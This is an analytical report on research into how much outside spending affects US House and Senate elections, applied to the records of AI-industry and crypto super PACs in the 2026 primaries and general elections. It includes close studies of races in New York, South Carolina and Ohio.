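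The Monkey Cage's *Outside Spending in House Races* (2012) appeared within days of that year's election, the first full cycle with super PACs. It quoted an analysis by Lee Drutman that found no observable relationship between outside spending in House races and the chance of winning. Drutman added that outside money may have had some connection with vote shares, but not enough to affect seats. The analysis was a first look at raw data and made no serious attempt to deal with selection.

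Gulati and Farrar-Myers (2017), in *The Impact of Outside Group Expenditures in U.S. House Elections, 2010-2014*, studied every contested House race in three elections, about 1,150 in all. They predicted vote share from the district's partisan lean, the challenger's experience, the ratio of the candidates' own spending, and outside spending for each side. In races with an incumbent, the candidates' own spending mattered in all three elections. In 2014, for example, a challenger who matched the incumbent's spending did almost six points better than one who spent nothing.

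Outside money had no detectable effect in any year, with or without an incumbent running. When Gulati and Farrar-Myers added outside money to candidates' money as if the two were equivalent, their models fitted slightly worse in four of six comparisons. The estimates are also small, and none of those for races with an incumbent implies more than about a third of a point from a tenfold increase in outside spending.

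Even so, the study can't establish that outside money has no effect. Gulati and Farrar-Myers report that none of the estimates is statistically significant, but in their printed figures one is more than twice its standard error. That estimate shows that incumbents who got more outside help in 2012 did worse. This is probably because outside help arrives when a candidate is in trouble, as Jacobson argued about incumbents' own spending. The same bias could be hiding a real benefit elsewhere in the results.

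Gulati and Farrar-Myers's evidence on where outside groups spend supports this reading. In 2014, outside groups were more likely to enter competitive races, races without an incumbent, and races where the candidates were already spending heavily. They spent nothing in 200 races. Gulati and Farrar-Myers concluded that outside groups rarely matter because candidates' budgets are much larger than theirs and opposing outside groups probably match their spending. They also suggest that voters may ignore outside ads as noise, or that the ads only repeat what the candidate is already saying.

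In *Help or Hindrance?*, Baker found that early television ads from nonprofits made the spending of challengers and open-seat candidates less effective in the 2012 and 2014 House races. Early super PAC ads had no significant effect. Baker's explanation is that the law pushes nonprofits toward ads about policy, which take control of the agenda away from candidates who are still introducing themselves. Both AI networks run issue ads through nonprofits, so the finding is relevant to them, though it rests on two election years.

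### Cox's model of the whole contest

*The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox, 2024) models an election as a four-stage game. First, the incumbent decides whether to run and how moderate a position to take. Second, challengers make the same choices. Third, candidates, parties, PACs and super PACs spend in the primaries. Fourth, the primary winners' supporters spend again in the general election. All players anticipate the later stages, so a challenger may decide not to run because of the spending they expect.

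Cox estimated the model on House races from 2002 to 2018. To separate the effect of money from the reasons for giving it, Cox used changes in the incomes of out-of-state donors. When these donors earn more, the committees they fund can spend more, but the donors' higher incomes shouldn't otherwise affect the race. The table gives the estimated effectiveness of each kind of spender. The estimates have no natural unit and can be used only to compare spenders within a column.

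| Spender | General election | Republican primaries | Democratic primaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| Super PAC | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.004 (may be zero) |
| Party or traditional PAC | 0.018 (may be zero) | 0.004 (may be zero) | 0.023 (may be zero) |

The model applies these numbers to the square root of spending, so the gap between two spenders is larger in dollars than in the coefficients. A super PAC would need between eight and nine times the candidate's budget to have the same effect in a general election, but only about 1.7 times as much in a Republican primary. The margins of error are wide. The primary estimates are also less reliable because Cox did not use the donor instrument for them, so they may still contain a selection effect.

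Cox then solved the model again without super PACs. Republican candidates' share of the general election vote fell by 2.2 percent, for example from 50 percent to about 48.9, and Republicans won six or seven fewer of the 325 seats covered in an average cycle. The interval around the vote estimate just includes zero. Total general election spending in races with an incumbent fell by only 3 percent, because candidates, parties and other PACs made up part of the difference.

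Super PACs had modest effects on who ran. Without them, Republican challengers were 1.5 percent less likely to enter and Democratic challengers 0.9 percent more likely. Democratic incumbents were also slightly more likely to take an extreme position when no super PAC threatened them. This is weak evidence that a large reserve could make lawmakers cautious, as some AI groups hope, but Cox's measure places candidates on a single left-right scale and could not detect a change on AI alone.

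Cox also reran the general election with everyone's spending, entry and positions held fixed. The estimated effect of super PACs on vote share shrank by 92 percent on average and changed direction in 40 percent of districts. Calculations that multiply dollars by votes per dollar, like those above, also hold these factors fixed, so they are better for estimating the effect of one ad campaign than the effect of an industry's entry into politics.

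### Diminishing returns, replies and free-riding

Researchers disagree about how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. Jacobson found diminishing returns for challengers. In the version of the 1978 regression that allows for this, doubling a challenger's spending added about 2.5 points, whether the starting amount was $50,000 or $200,000. Sides and colleagues saw little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising, and Spenkuch and Toniatti also estimated roughly constant returns.

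The two findings are compatible if a challenger's first dollars buy name recognition, which a campaign can buy only once, and later dollars buy ordinary persuasion. An AI group should then expect its best return from candidates who are short of money and a smaller return from those who already have plenty of airtime.

Replies matter more in most general elections. In Cox's data, when a super PAC spent in a general election, a party or traditional PAC was also spending in 94 percent of cases. Kenkel and Meisels (2023), in *Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending*, a working draft, give a formula that makes the effect easy to see. In a district that leans to neither side, it reduces to

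*chance that D wins = (1 + D's spending) / (2 + D's spending + R's spending)*

with spending measured in units of effectiveness. If nobody spends, each side has a 50 percent chance. If D alone spends one unit, D's chance rises to 67 percent, and if R replies with one unit it returns to 50. When both sides have already spent three units, a fourth from D raises the chance only to 56 percent.

Cox simulated a ban on Republican super PACs alone, and Republicans lost a percentage point more of the vote than when both parties' super PACs were removed. Each side's spending seems to achieve nothing only because the other side's spending offsets it, which is why donors keep paying for ads. For the same reason, a study that finds no effect from total outside spending doesn't show what would happen if one network stopped spending.

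A candidate's allies can also offset a group's spending. If an AI super PAC puts $1 million behind a candidate, the candidate's other supporters can save their money for another race. Kenkel and Meisels note that about 45 percent of House candidates in contested races since 2004 had at least two outside groups spending for them, so this free-riding is far from complete. They estimate that super PACs, unlike party committees, behave as if they care only about winning, not about their share of the credit. Such a group should spend less when others are already spending, but AI groups that want a grateful member of Congress may not.

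### Why a super PAC pays more for airtime

A super PAC also gets fewer ads than a candidate for the same money. During the last 45 days before a primary and the last 60 before a general election, federal law requires television stations to sell candidates airtime at the lowest rate they charge any commercial advertiser for the same kind of slot. Super PACs have no right to that rate, so stations charge them the market price, and demand peaks in the same weeks.

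Cox lists the subsidised rate among the reasons candidates get more votes per dollar, along with ads that stay closer to the candidate's message and are less likely to be negative. The premium that super PACs pay over the candidate's price varies by station and date. The estimate of one point of margin per $1 million falls to about 0.7 points if a super PAC pays one and a half times the candidate's price, and to 0.5 if it pays double.

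A group can avoid some of the premium by reserving autumn airtime in the spring, but then it has to guess which races will be close. Contribution caps stop it from giving all the money to the candidate instead. Running the ads earlier, when stations have more time to sell, doesn't help if the effect of summer ads is gone by November.

### Primaries

Outside money is most likely to go unanswered in primaries. In Cox's data, super PACs spent in only 13 percent of House primaries, but in 43 percent of those they were the only spender other than the candidates.

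LegBranch's *Interest groups are out-performing the parties in congressional primaries*, by Cory Manento, compares open-seat House primaries before and after super PACs arrived. When party organisations and interest groups preferred different candidates, the interest groups' candidate won 29 percent of the time before 2012 and 60 percent from 2012 to 2016. In Florida's 19th District in 2012, Trey Radel, a former television anchor with no political experience, beat three better-connected Republicans. Super PACs spent over $100,000 more for Radel than all outside groups spent for the other three.

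The change in who won is real, but it is hard to attribute to the money because interest groups choose whom to back, and 2012 to 2016 was a bad period for party favourites for other reasons, especially among Republicans. Manento tests this more directly using races where a few groups outspent a broader coalition. Candidates backed by the few groups won six of 17 such races before 2012 and 18 of 34 afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce.

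Evidence on candidates' own fundraising looks much stronger. In *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success* (2016, final version 2017), Bonica found that the candidate who raises the most usually wins contested primaries, and that early money is an especially good predictor. Candidates who fall behind in the first 90 days often drop out. Case and Porter have since built standard measures of early money for House races in *Conceptualizing and measuring early campaign fundraising in congressional elections*, and these measures also predict later fundraising and success.

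These findings don't establish that early money causes victory, and Bonica acknowledges that donors may simply be picking likely winners. Early donations also come largely through a candidate's professional contacts, and someone with a wide network probably has better endorsements, staff and judgement. Early money may also work partly as a signal, persuading party organisations and rival candidates that a campaign is serious, but super PAC money is much weaker evidence of a candidate's local support.

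The 2022 Democratic primary in Oregon's 6th District shows the risk of applying Bonica's results too broadly. Outside groups spent about $12.3 million for Carrick Flynn, most of it from a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, and $1.7 million for Andrea Salinas. Flynn had roughly 90 percent of all the money in the race. Bonica's results would have implied about an 85 percent chance of winning, but Salinas got about twice as many votes as he did. The candidates Bonica studied had mostly raised their money from many people over months, and the pattern doesn't carry over to a candidate backed mainly by one wealthy donor.

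The case for spending in primaries therefore rests on fewer replies from opponents, the lack of party labels to guide voters, and Cox's estimates for Republicans. A primary electorate may also be a fifth the size of November's, so the same money can buy more ads per voter when the ads are aimed at registered party members. But the border studies excluded primary ads, and nobody has a comparably careful estimate of their effect.

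### From margin to the chance of winning

A donor who wants seats needs to know how much a point of margin is worth. Before the election the final margin is uncertain. Suppose it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* (the candidate's expected lead) and standard deviation *s*. The candidate wins if the margin is above zero, so

*chance of winning = Φ(m/s)*

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Raising the expected lead by one point increases the chance by about

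*φ(m/s) / s*

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table uses *s* = 5 points, an assumption that suits a House race late in the campaign.

| Expected lead | Chance of winning | Value of one extra point of margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.0 percentage points |
| 5 | 84% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 98% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The last column is the same whether a candidate leads or trails by a given margin. An extra point raises the chance of winning about seven times as much in a tied race as in one that either side leads by ten. If $1 million buys one point, putting $1 million into each of ten tied races would win 0.8 of a seat on average, or 0.4 if the super PAC pays twice the candidate rate for airtime. At the candidate rate, the same $10 million spread over races with a ten-point gap would win about a tenth of a seat.

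The formula holds only for small shifts. If money could move a margin by five points, a candidate trailing by ten would go from a 2 percent chance of winning to 16 percent. That gain of about 14 percentage points is well over twice the 5.5 that the formula gives at 1.1 per point of margin. For large shifts, the correct gain is the difference between the values of Φ before and after the shift.

Primaries have few polls and no party labels, so their outcomes are more uncertain and *s* might be 10 instead of 5. One point then raises the chance of winning by 4 percentage points in a tied race and by 2.4 in a race with a ten-point gap. Picking the closest race therefore matters less in primaries, which suits a group that has to commit its money before anyone knows who is ahead.

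## Who won and lost with AI and crypto money in 2026

Crypto and AI groups won nearly every 2026 contest in which they backed the favourite, but lost most of the competitive general elections they entered. Neither record is good evidence of whether their ads worked, because the groups chose their races and a national swing to the Democrats decided many of the close ones.

### Fairshake's 92 percent

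After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake told an industry newsletter that the crypto network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. The network had claimed 91 percent in 2024. White split the 2026 record by how safe the races were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. (These figures add up to 84 wins in 92 races, slightly fewer than Fairshake claimed.)

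Fairshake won 10 of 18 competitive races, which is close to what chance would produce. Eighteen coin tosses come up heads ten or more times about 41 percent of the time. Fairshake won one of its four competitive general elections, which implies that it won nine of 14 competitive primaries.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group gives fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. This rewards the candidates' loyalty to the industry and raises the group's win rate. White's example is Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Of the 39 candidates it endorsed in 2024, 32 had at least a 75 percent chance of winning, and 27 of those had at least a 90 percent chance. At those odds, at least 28 of the 32 would be expected to win even if the endorsements had no effect.

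White's breakdown of spending by all crypto super PACs, not just Fairshake, shows how much the results can differ when counted by dollars instead of races.

| Crypto super PAC money, 2026 | Contests won | Contests lost | Money on winning side | Money on losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries, backing favourites | 49 | 0 | $28.1M | $0 |
| Primaries, competitive or backing underdogs | 11 | 6 | $30.8M | $17.9M |
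| General elections, backing favourites | 31 | 0 | $10.4M | $0 |
| General elections, competitive or backing underdogs | 1 | 7 | $13.5M | $69.5M |

The 80 bets on favourites cost about $0.5 million each and the other 25 cost about $5.3 million each, but a win rate counts them all equally. 51 percent of the money was on the losing side. That figure is also distorted, because the Ohio Senate race alone accounted for more than $64 million, nearly three-quarters of all the losing money.

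Money has the most effect in tied races, so a group trying to change who holds seats should expect to lose about half the races it spends on. Putting half its money behind losing candidates therefore doesn't show that a group spent badly. A 92 percent win rate suggests that a group's spending could not have changed the result in most of its races.

### The AI groups' records

Leading the Future backed three Republicans in the March 3 primaries in Texas and North Carolina, spending at least $500,000 on each, and all three won. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the seats as red enough to make all three near-certain members of Congress. President Trump had endorsed one of them, Jessica Steinmann, so the group's record may owe more to picking strong candidates than to its spending.

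Two weeks later, AI and crypto groups spent almost $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). In one House primary, Leading the Future's Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., and Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million opposing him. His loss counts as a defeat for the first AI network and a victory for the second.

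By June, Leading the Future had entered nearly 30 races (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By Gage's count, the network backed candidates in three competitive general elections, and all three lost: Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

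Leading the Future's record of no wins in three competitive races counts Buckhout's race as a loss and leaves out Jared Moskowitz's in Florida. The network spent its $509,000 for Buckhout on the March primary, which Buckhout won, so White lists that race as a mixed result. Sataua includes Moskowitz's race among the most competitive, and Moskowitz won with Think Big's support. The record becomes one win in four if Moskowitz's race is included, or one in three if Buckhout's is also excluded.

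None of these versions is much evidence of what the ads did. Flint lost by 5.8 points after the network spent $590,428 on the race. Studies of past House races estimate that $1 million shifts the margin by one point. At that rate, the network's money was worth about 0.6 points at most, too little to change the result.

Gage lists four Democrats and five Republicans backed by the Public First network. All four Democrats won, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only Republican who did. In Moskowitz's race, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on the losing candidate, Scott Singer, more than three times what Think Big spent on the winner. Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group on the light-regulation side, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost.

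Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the best record on paper. All five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets lost, as did all six of Tomorrow Together's. On November 4, White still listed three of Guardrails Alliance's races as too close to call, in Arizona's 1st District, California's 34th and Montana's 1st. Flint conceded in Montana. Jay Feely lost in Arizona, which the Associated Press called on November 5 in *Democrat Amish Shah wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Jimmy Gomez lost in California, as Walker reported the same day in *AIPAC-Funded House Dem Loses to DSA-Backed Challenger in California* (2026).

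The usual 11-for-11 tally includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups spent against him, so there were ten losing candidates, nine of them Republicans. Political experts had expected Jay Feely's district to lean Democratic (Ryman, 2026, *Democrat Amish Shah holds commanding lead over Republican Jay Feely*), so he was probably behind before any AI money arrived. Gomez, the one Democrat, lost to a challenger backed by the Democratic Socialists of America. The swing between the parties can't explain that loss, but a good year for the left might, because at least six candidates backed by the same organization won seats in Congress.

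### How much of the money went to close races

Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PAC spending went to contested general elections, while White wrote that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money went to competitive races. These figures can both be right because they cover different spenders and different contests.

| Measure | Spenders | Contests | Competitive share |
|---|---|---|---|
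| Sledge, late October | AI networks | General elections only, as a share of all spending | 5% |
| White, November 4 | Crypto and AI | Apparently primaries and general elections | Nearly 75% |
| White's election-night tracker | Crypto and AI | General elections, as a share of general-election spending | 83% |
| Calculated from White's November 13 breakdown | Crypto only | Primaries and general elections | 77% |

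Crypto explains most of the difference. In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if it is rated Toss-up or Lean. By that definition, crypto and AI groups put $92.4 million of their $112 million in general-election money into 16 competitive races. Judging by the breakdown above, about $83 million of the $92.4 million came from crypto groups and roughly $9 million from AI groups of every kind. That $9 million is about 12 percent of the AI groups' spending for the cycle. Sledge's figure of 5 percent, or roughly $3 million, is lower because it leaves out the last days of the campaign and appears to cover only the two main networks.

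Sledge found that most of the two networks' primary money went to contests with uncertain outcomes, including $21.3 million spent for and against Alex Bores in New York. AI groups put most of their money into close contests, but these were primaries decided by the summer, so the November tallies cover only a small part of what the groups tried to do.

Primary results look better for the spenders. In the 88 seats where White's tracker could score crypto and AI primary money, the spenders got the result they wanted in 80 (91 percent), had mixed results in four and failed in four. Only 72 percent of the dollars were on the winning side because, as with Fairshake, the groups spent far more per contest in the ones they lost.

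### The Democratic wave

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, including some that had once looked deeply Republican (CBS News, *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats*, 2026). Even Richard Hudson, the seven-term congressman who ran the House Republicans' campaign committee, lost his seat (PBS News, *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect*, 2026). A swing that large would lower the win rate of any group that backed Republicans in close races and inflate the win rate of any group that backed Democrats.

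The candidates whom Gage names for the two main AI networks, including Moskowitz but leaving out other safe-seat winners, show the pattern.

| Network | Democrats backed | Republicans backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Both | 5 of 5 won | 1 of 8 won |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gets 12 of these 13 results right. The networks want different AI laws, but their records look alike after accounting for party, and the same is true when crypto is included. White's November 4 list has nine competitive races that the crypto and AI side lost, and it had helped the Republican in all nine.

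The pro-Israel lobby AIPAC offers a rough comparison from outside the technology industry. It put more than $55 million into races it lost and did much worse than in earlier cycles, according to Responsible Statecraft's *AIPAC dumped more than $55 million into losing midterm races* (2026). Technology groups were therefore not the only well-funded interest groups to have a bad election. But AIPAC is itself controversial, so the comparison can't distinguish a bad year for big spenders in general from separate backlashes against each of them.

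Pre-election ratings are a better baseline than a raw win rate, but they underestimated the Democratic wave. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected*, compared ten forecasts with the results and found more than a dozen House seats that Democrats won although every forecaster had called them toss-ups or favoured the Republican. Several of the winners had spent far less than their opponents. A Republican who lost a toss-up after AI groups spent against him did no worse than many Republicans whom those groups ignored.

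The date of the rating also matters. Less than two weeks before the election, the Cook Political Report moved 19 House races toward the Democrats and none toward the Republicans (Stanton, 2026, *Map Shows Closest House Races as Cook Shifts 19 Seats Toward Democrats*). Anyone who judges the AI groups by summer ratings will credit their money with some of that late movement.

The defeat of all nine Republican targets is less impressive than it sounds for the same reason. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of losing, all nine would lose only once in 512 tries. If each had a 90 percent chance, all nine would lose 39 percent of the time. Close races also aren't independent, since a national swing that forecasters underestimate tips many of them the same way. Hashim (2026), an informed observer, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't decide votes outside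 some local races and ballot measures, but did not test this.

### Testing the money against forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the candidates AI groups backed in 2026 with similar candidates they ignored. Most of the data for one exists. Several forecasters published predictions for individual House seats, and Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, graded eight of them after the vote, including Morris's own. FEC filings supply the spending data. The comparison would estimate:

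*surprise = national miss + b × net AI money + chance*

The surprise is the Democrat's actual margin minus the forecast margin. The national miss is the amount by which forecasters underestimated Democrats everywhere, which we would estimate from races without AI money. Net AI money is spending to help the Democrat minus spending to help the Republican, in millions of dollars. We want to estimate *b*, the points of margin that $1 million bought.

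The forecast should date from just before the AI money arrived. An election-eve forecast draws on polls taken after the ads ran, so it already includes part of their effect and would make *b* too small. An older forecast misses the late swing. This doesn't matter if the swing was the same everywhere, but Democrats' gains in places like Texas, Kansas and South Carolina suggest it may not have been. Backed races would need to be compared with unbacked races of the same party, rating and kind of district. The analysis would also need to account for spending by parties, candidates and crypto groups, which often went to the same races.

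Even a careful comparison of backed and unbacked races would probably not detect an effect, because the groups spent little per race. If AI groups spent $600,000 in each backed race, that spending added 0.6 points of margin, and results typically differ from forecasts by 5 points after removing the national miss, then reducing the standard error to 0.3 points, half the expected effect, would take about 550 backed races and 550 unbacked ones. The House has only 435 seats. If the groups spent $5 million per race and each million still added a point, eight backed races and eight matches would bring the standard error down to half the expected effect, though the other side would almost certainly respond to spending on that scale.

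Selection bias would remain a problem. A super PAC sees private polls that forecasters don't, so it may enter a race because it knows the candidate is doing better, or worse, than public polls suggest. A group could remove this bias by listing twice as many close races as it can afford and funding a random half, but it would have to give up some control over its strategy and publish the list.

Primaries are even harder because they have few public forecasts to use as a baseline. A researcher would need polls taken before the ads began and a record of the primaries the networks considered but skipped.

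## Four races examined closely

Win–loss tallies don't show when the money arrived, how the polls moved or how opponents responded, so this section looks closely at four well-known races. Candidates with heavy AI or crypto backing lost in New York, South Carolina and Oregon. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown lost to a crypto-backed opponent in 2024. He beat another in 2026, when crypto groups spent more than they had in 2024 but voters had turned against the president's party.

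| Contest | Industry money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary, June 2026 | $8.1M against Alex Bores; $13M to $19M for him | Micah Lasher 39%, Bores 35% |
| South Carolina Senate, November 2026 | $3.2M to $4.8M for Darline Graham | Annie Andrews 51.1%, Graham 46.7% |
| Ohio Senate, November 2024 | About $40M in crypto money to defeat Sherrod Brown | Bernie Moreno 50.1%, Brown 46.5% |
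| Ohio Senate special election, November 2026 | More than $64M in crypto money against Brown or for Jon Husted | Brown 48.5%, Husted 46.6%, with 88% counted |
| Oregon 6th District, Democratic primary, May 2022 | $12.3M in outside money for Carrick Flynn | Andrea Salinas about 36%, Flynn about 18% |

### New York's 12th District, 2026

The 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary in effect chooses its member of Congress. Jerrold Nadler, who first won election in 1992, did not run again. He endorsed Lasher on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Lasher had once worked for Nadler. He and Bores both served in the State Assembly, Lasher representing the West Side and Bores the East Side.

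Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Lasher co-sponsored it. Axios noted that Lasher also supports a moratorium on building data centers. A donor who wanted light regulation therefore had little to gain, in policy terms, from either man beating the other.

Leading the Future began running ads against Bores in December 2025. Public First's Democratic arm responded with $450,000 two months later, by which time Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). Bores bought no advertising of his own until May 11, according to AIChief's retelling of a story in The Verge.

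| Date, 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores | Bores | Lasher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1M | $0.45M | | |
| Early March | $1.95M | $0.6M | 20%, 11% and 11% in three polls | 19%, 11% and 6% |
| Mid-May | $2.4M | | 20% | 22% |
| June 17 | | Over $10M | | |
| June 23, primary | $8.1M | $13M to $19M | 35% | 39% |

Sources agree on how much was spent attacking Bores but not on how much was spent supporting him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's share of the support at about $13 million, and Sataua put it at about $15 million. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cited a Politico tally of $18 million that also covers a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) used Transformer's count of $19.4 million. Sledge counted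 a combined $21.3 million from the two main networks. Subtracting the $8.1 million spent on attacks leaves $13.2 million, which supports the NOTUS figure for Public First.

Lasher also had a wealthy supporter in former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who backed a super PAC that spent $10 million for him. On the broadest count, outside groups spent $19.4 million helping Bores and about $18.1 million either attacking him or promoting his main rival. Because the two sums were nearly equal, the result is weak evidence of what either would have done alone.

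The early polls are hard to use because interested parties paid for most of them. Public First gave Transformer a poll with Bores at 20 percent, a point ahead of Lasher, and its figures match Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026). Leading the Future's own poll had Bores at 11 percent, behind Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, and the lawyer George Conway. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) also had Bores at 11 percent. Conway's campaign, which commissioned the GQR poll, had no obvious reason to skew Bores's figure in favor of either AI camp. Prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

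The Public Policy Polling survey is the best evidence on whether the attacks lost Bores votes or brought him attention, because it asked what voters had heard. Four in five had seen, heard or read at least a little about Bores lately. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 56 percent said that it was mostly negative and 9 percent that it was mostly positive. Bores and Lasher had the same favourable rating, 25 percent, but 19 percent viewed Bores unfavourably, compared with 9 percent for Lasher. Bores was better known than Lasher, and the entire difference came from voters who disliked him.

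Older voters account for much of this. Among those over 65, who made up 40 percent of the sample, 26 percent had an unfavourable view of Bores and 15 percent a favourable one. Among those 45 and younger, 10 percent had an unfavourable view and 40 percent a favourable one, although they had heard more about him and were just as likely to say that what they had heard was negative. The ads may have persuaded older people, who watch more television, while younger people took an attack by AI investors as a recommendation. Or Bores may have appealed to younger voters from the start. The poll had no earlier wave that could separate the two explanations.

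The argument that the attacks helped Bores depends on his having been little known before them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. An interviewee in The Verge (2026) also said Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the industry targeted him. But Calvin is a partisan in the dispute. Early polls put Bores anywhere from 11 to 20 percent after two months of attacks, so a rise from single digits could have been large or trivial.

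By mid-May the race had narrowed to two candidates. An independent Emerson College Polling survey of 425 likely voters had Lasher at 22 percent, Bores at 20 and 32 percent undecided. Leading the Future then spent more than twice as much in the last five weeks as it had in the previous five months. Between that poll and the primary, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 17, a small difference given about $5.7 million of extra attacks, but Public First and its allies were also spending most of their money in those weeks. Older voters still leaned to Lasher, who led by 32 to 21 percent at the start of June in a Siena poll of people aged 50 and over commissioned by AARP (2026).

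A rough calculation shows why both accounts can be true. Bores lost by four points after $8.1 million of attacks, or about half a point of margin per $1 million. Studies of House general elections imply that a super PAC paying double the candidate's price for airtime moves the margin by about that much. If everything else had stayed the same, the attacks could have been just enough to beat him.

Without the attacks, Public First would have had less reason to back Bores, and much of the $13 million to $19 million might have gone elsewhere. At the same rate of half a point per million dollars, that money was worth 6.5 to 9.5 points to him, so the spending on both sides would have left him two to six points better off than if AI groups had ignored the district. The rate could easily be wrong here, because broadcast ads mostly reach people outside the district. The New York television market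 has about 20 million people, and fewer than 800,000 of them live in the district.

The money supporting Bores also gave his opponents a way to attack him. At a debate in early June, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to his technology backers (Fortune, 2026). Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told The Verge that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic". Voters who disliked AI money in general could hold it against the candidate who was receiving more of it.

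Leading the Future had told The New Republic, for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that it was proud to oppose the groups supporting Bores. After Bores lost, Vlasto told Axios only that the organisation would keep backing candidates who support a national framework. Calvin took that restraint as a sign that the network didn't think it had caused the result. NOTUS nonetheless called the result one of the network's first wins in a competitive election.

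Lasher told both AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them, and he promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. According to Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, Public First hoped to say that it had elected a champion of AI regulation, while Leading the Future wanted other politicians to see what happens to a lawmaker who regulates without the industry's input (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores similarly said in his concession that powerful people had "wanted to make me an example".

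The attack's target lost his bid for Congress, though Rogelberg noted that Lasher was expected to win anyway. The seat did not go to a member friendlier to the industry.

### South Carolina Senate, 2026

Senator Lindsey Graham died in July 2026, and his sister Darline filled the seat. To keep it, she had to win a special Republican primary in August, a runoff and the general election, all within four months. Portuondo (2026), in *Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary*, reported that lesser-known Republicans in the primary were already using the issue of AI infrastructure to undercut their rivals. In an August debate, Darline Graham said, "We need to build data centers."

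American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, supported her through the runoff and the general election, and Building the Future, the network's data center group, joined later. Most counts of their spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, and White put the total at nearly $4.1 million the morning after the vote. Another large backer, a Republican super PAC, put $5 million into the race, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* (2026).

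Graham's Democratic opponent, the doctor Annie Andrews, made the donors a campaign issue. Her website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), quoted Graham speaking in favour of data centers, then named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the people paying for ads supporting Graham. In late September it put their spending at $1.1 million. It also cited a nearly $3 billion data center project in Spartanburg that residents had gone to court over. A separate group, Government That Works PAC, ran a television ad with the same nickname, claiming that data centers were funding Graham's campaign "so they get no regulations".

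Rouhandeh reported a New York Times/Siena poll on October 28 that showed the candidates tied at 48 percent. Six days later Andrews won by 4.4 points. The poll came after the AI groups had spent most of their money, so it can't serve as a baseline. A four-point gap between a poll and a result is also ordinary.

Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. It had reasons to say so, but four of the five Republicans on its side also lost. Andrews told Newsweek that voters wanted a senator who would "stand up to data centers and special interests", in a list that began with the cost of living and ended with health care. Local reporting supports a modest version of this claim. WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews' victory in South Carolina* (2026) found that the candidates' positions on data centers mattered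 personally to some voters.

For the AI money to have lost Graham the seat, anger at it must have cut her margin by more than 4.4 points, even if the ads gained her nothing. Sides and colleagues estimated that a vote in a Senate race costs about $200 in advertising. At that price, $4.8 million buys 24,000 votes. If 1.8 million people voted, that is about 1.3 points of vote share, or 2.7 points of margin. If the ads gained her that much, the anger must have cut her margin by more than seven points. The 2.7-point figure is generous, since super PACs pay more for airtime and part of the money went to the primary and runoff.

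Both are possible, but other explanations are easier to support. Donald Trump carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024, so the margin moved by roughly 22 points. Kansas, which Trump carried by about 16 points, also elected a Democratic senator in 2026, Adam Hamilton, and AI groups spent only $81,000 there on the Republican. A swing of that size could therefore have happened without the "Data Center Darline" label. Graham was also new to office, and Andrews could have attacked her remarks on data centers even if the AI groups had spent nothing.

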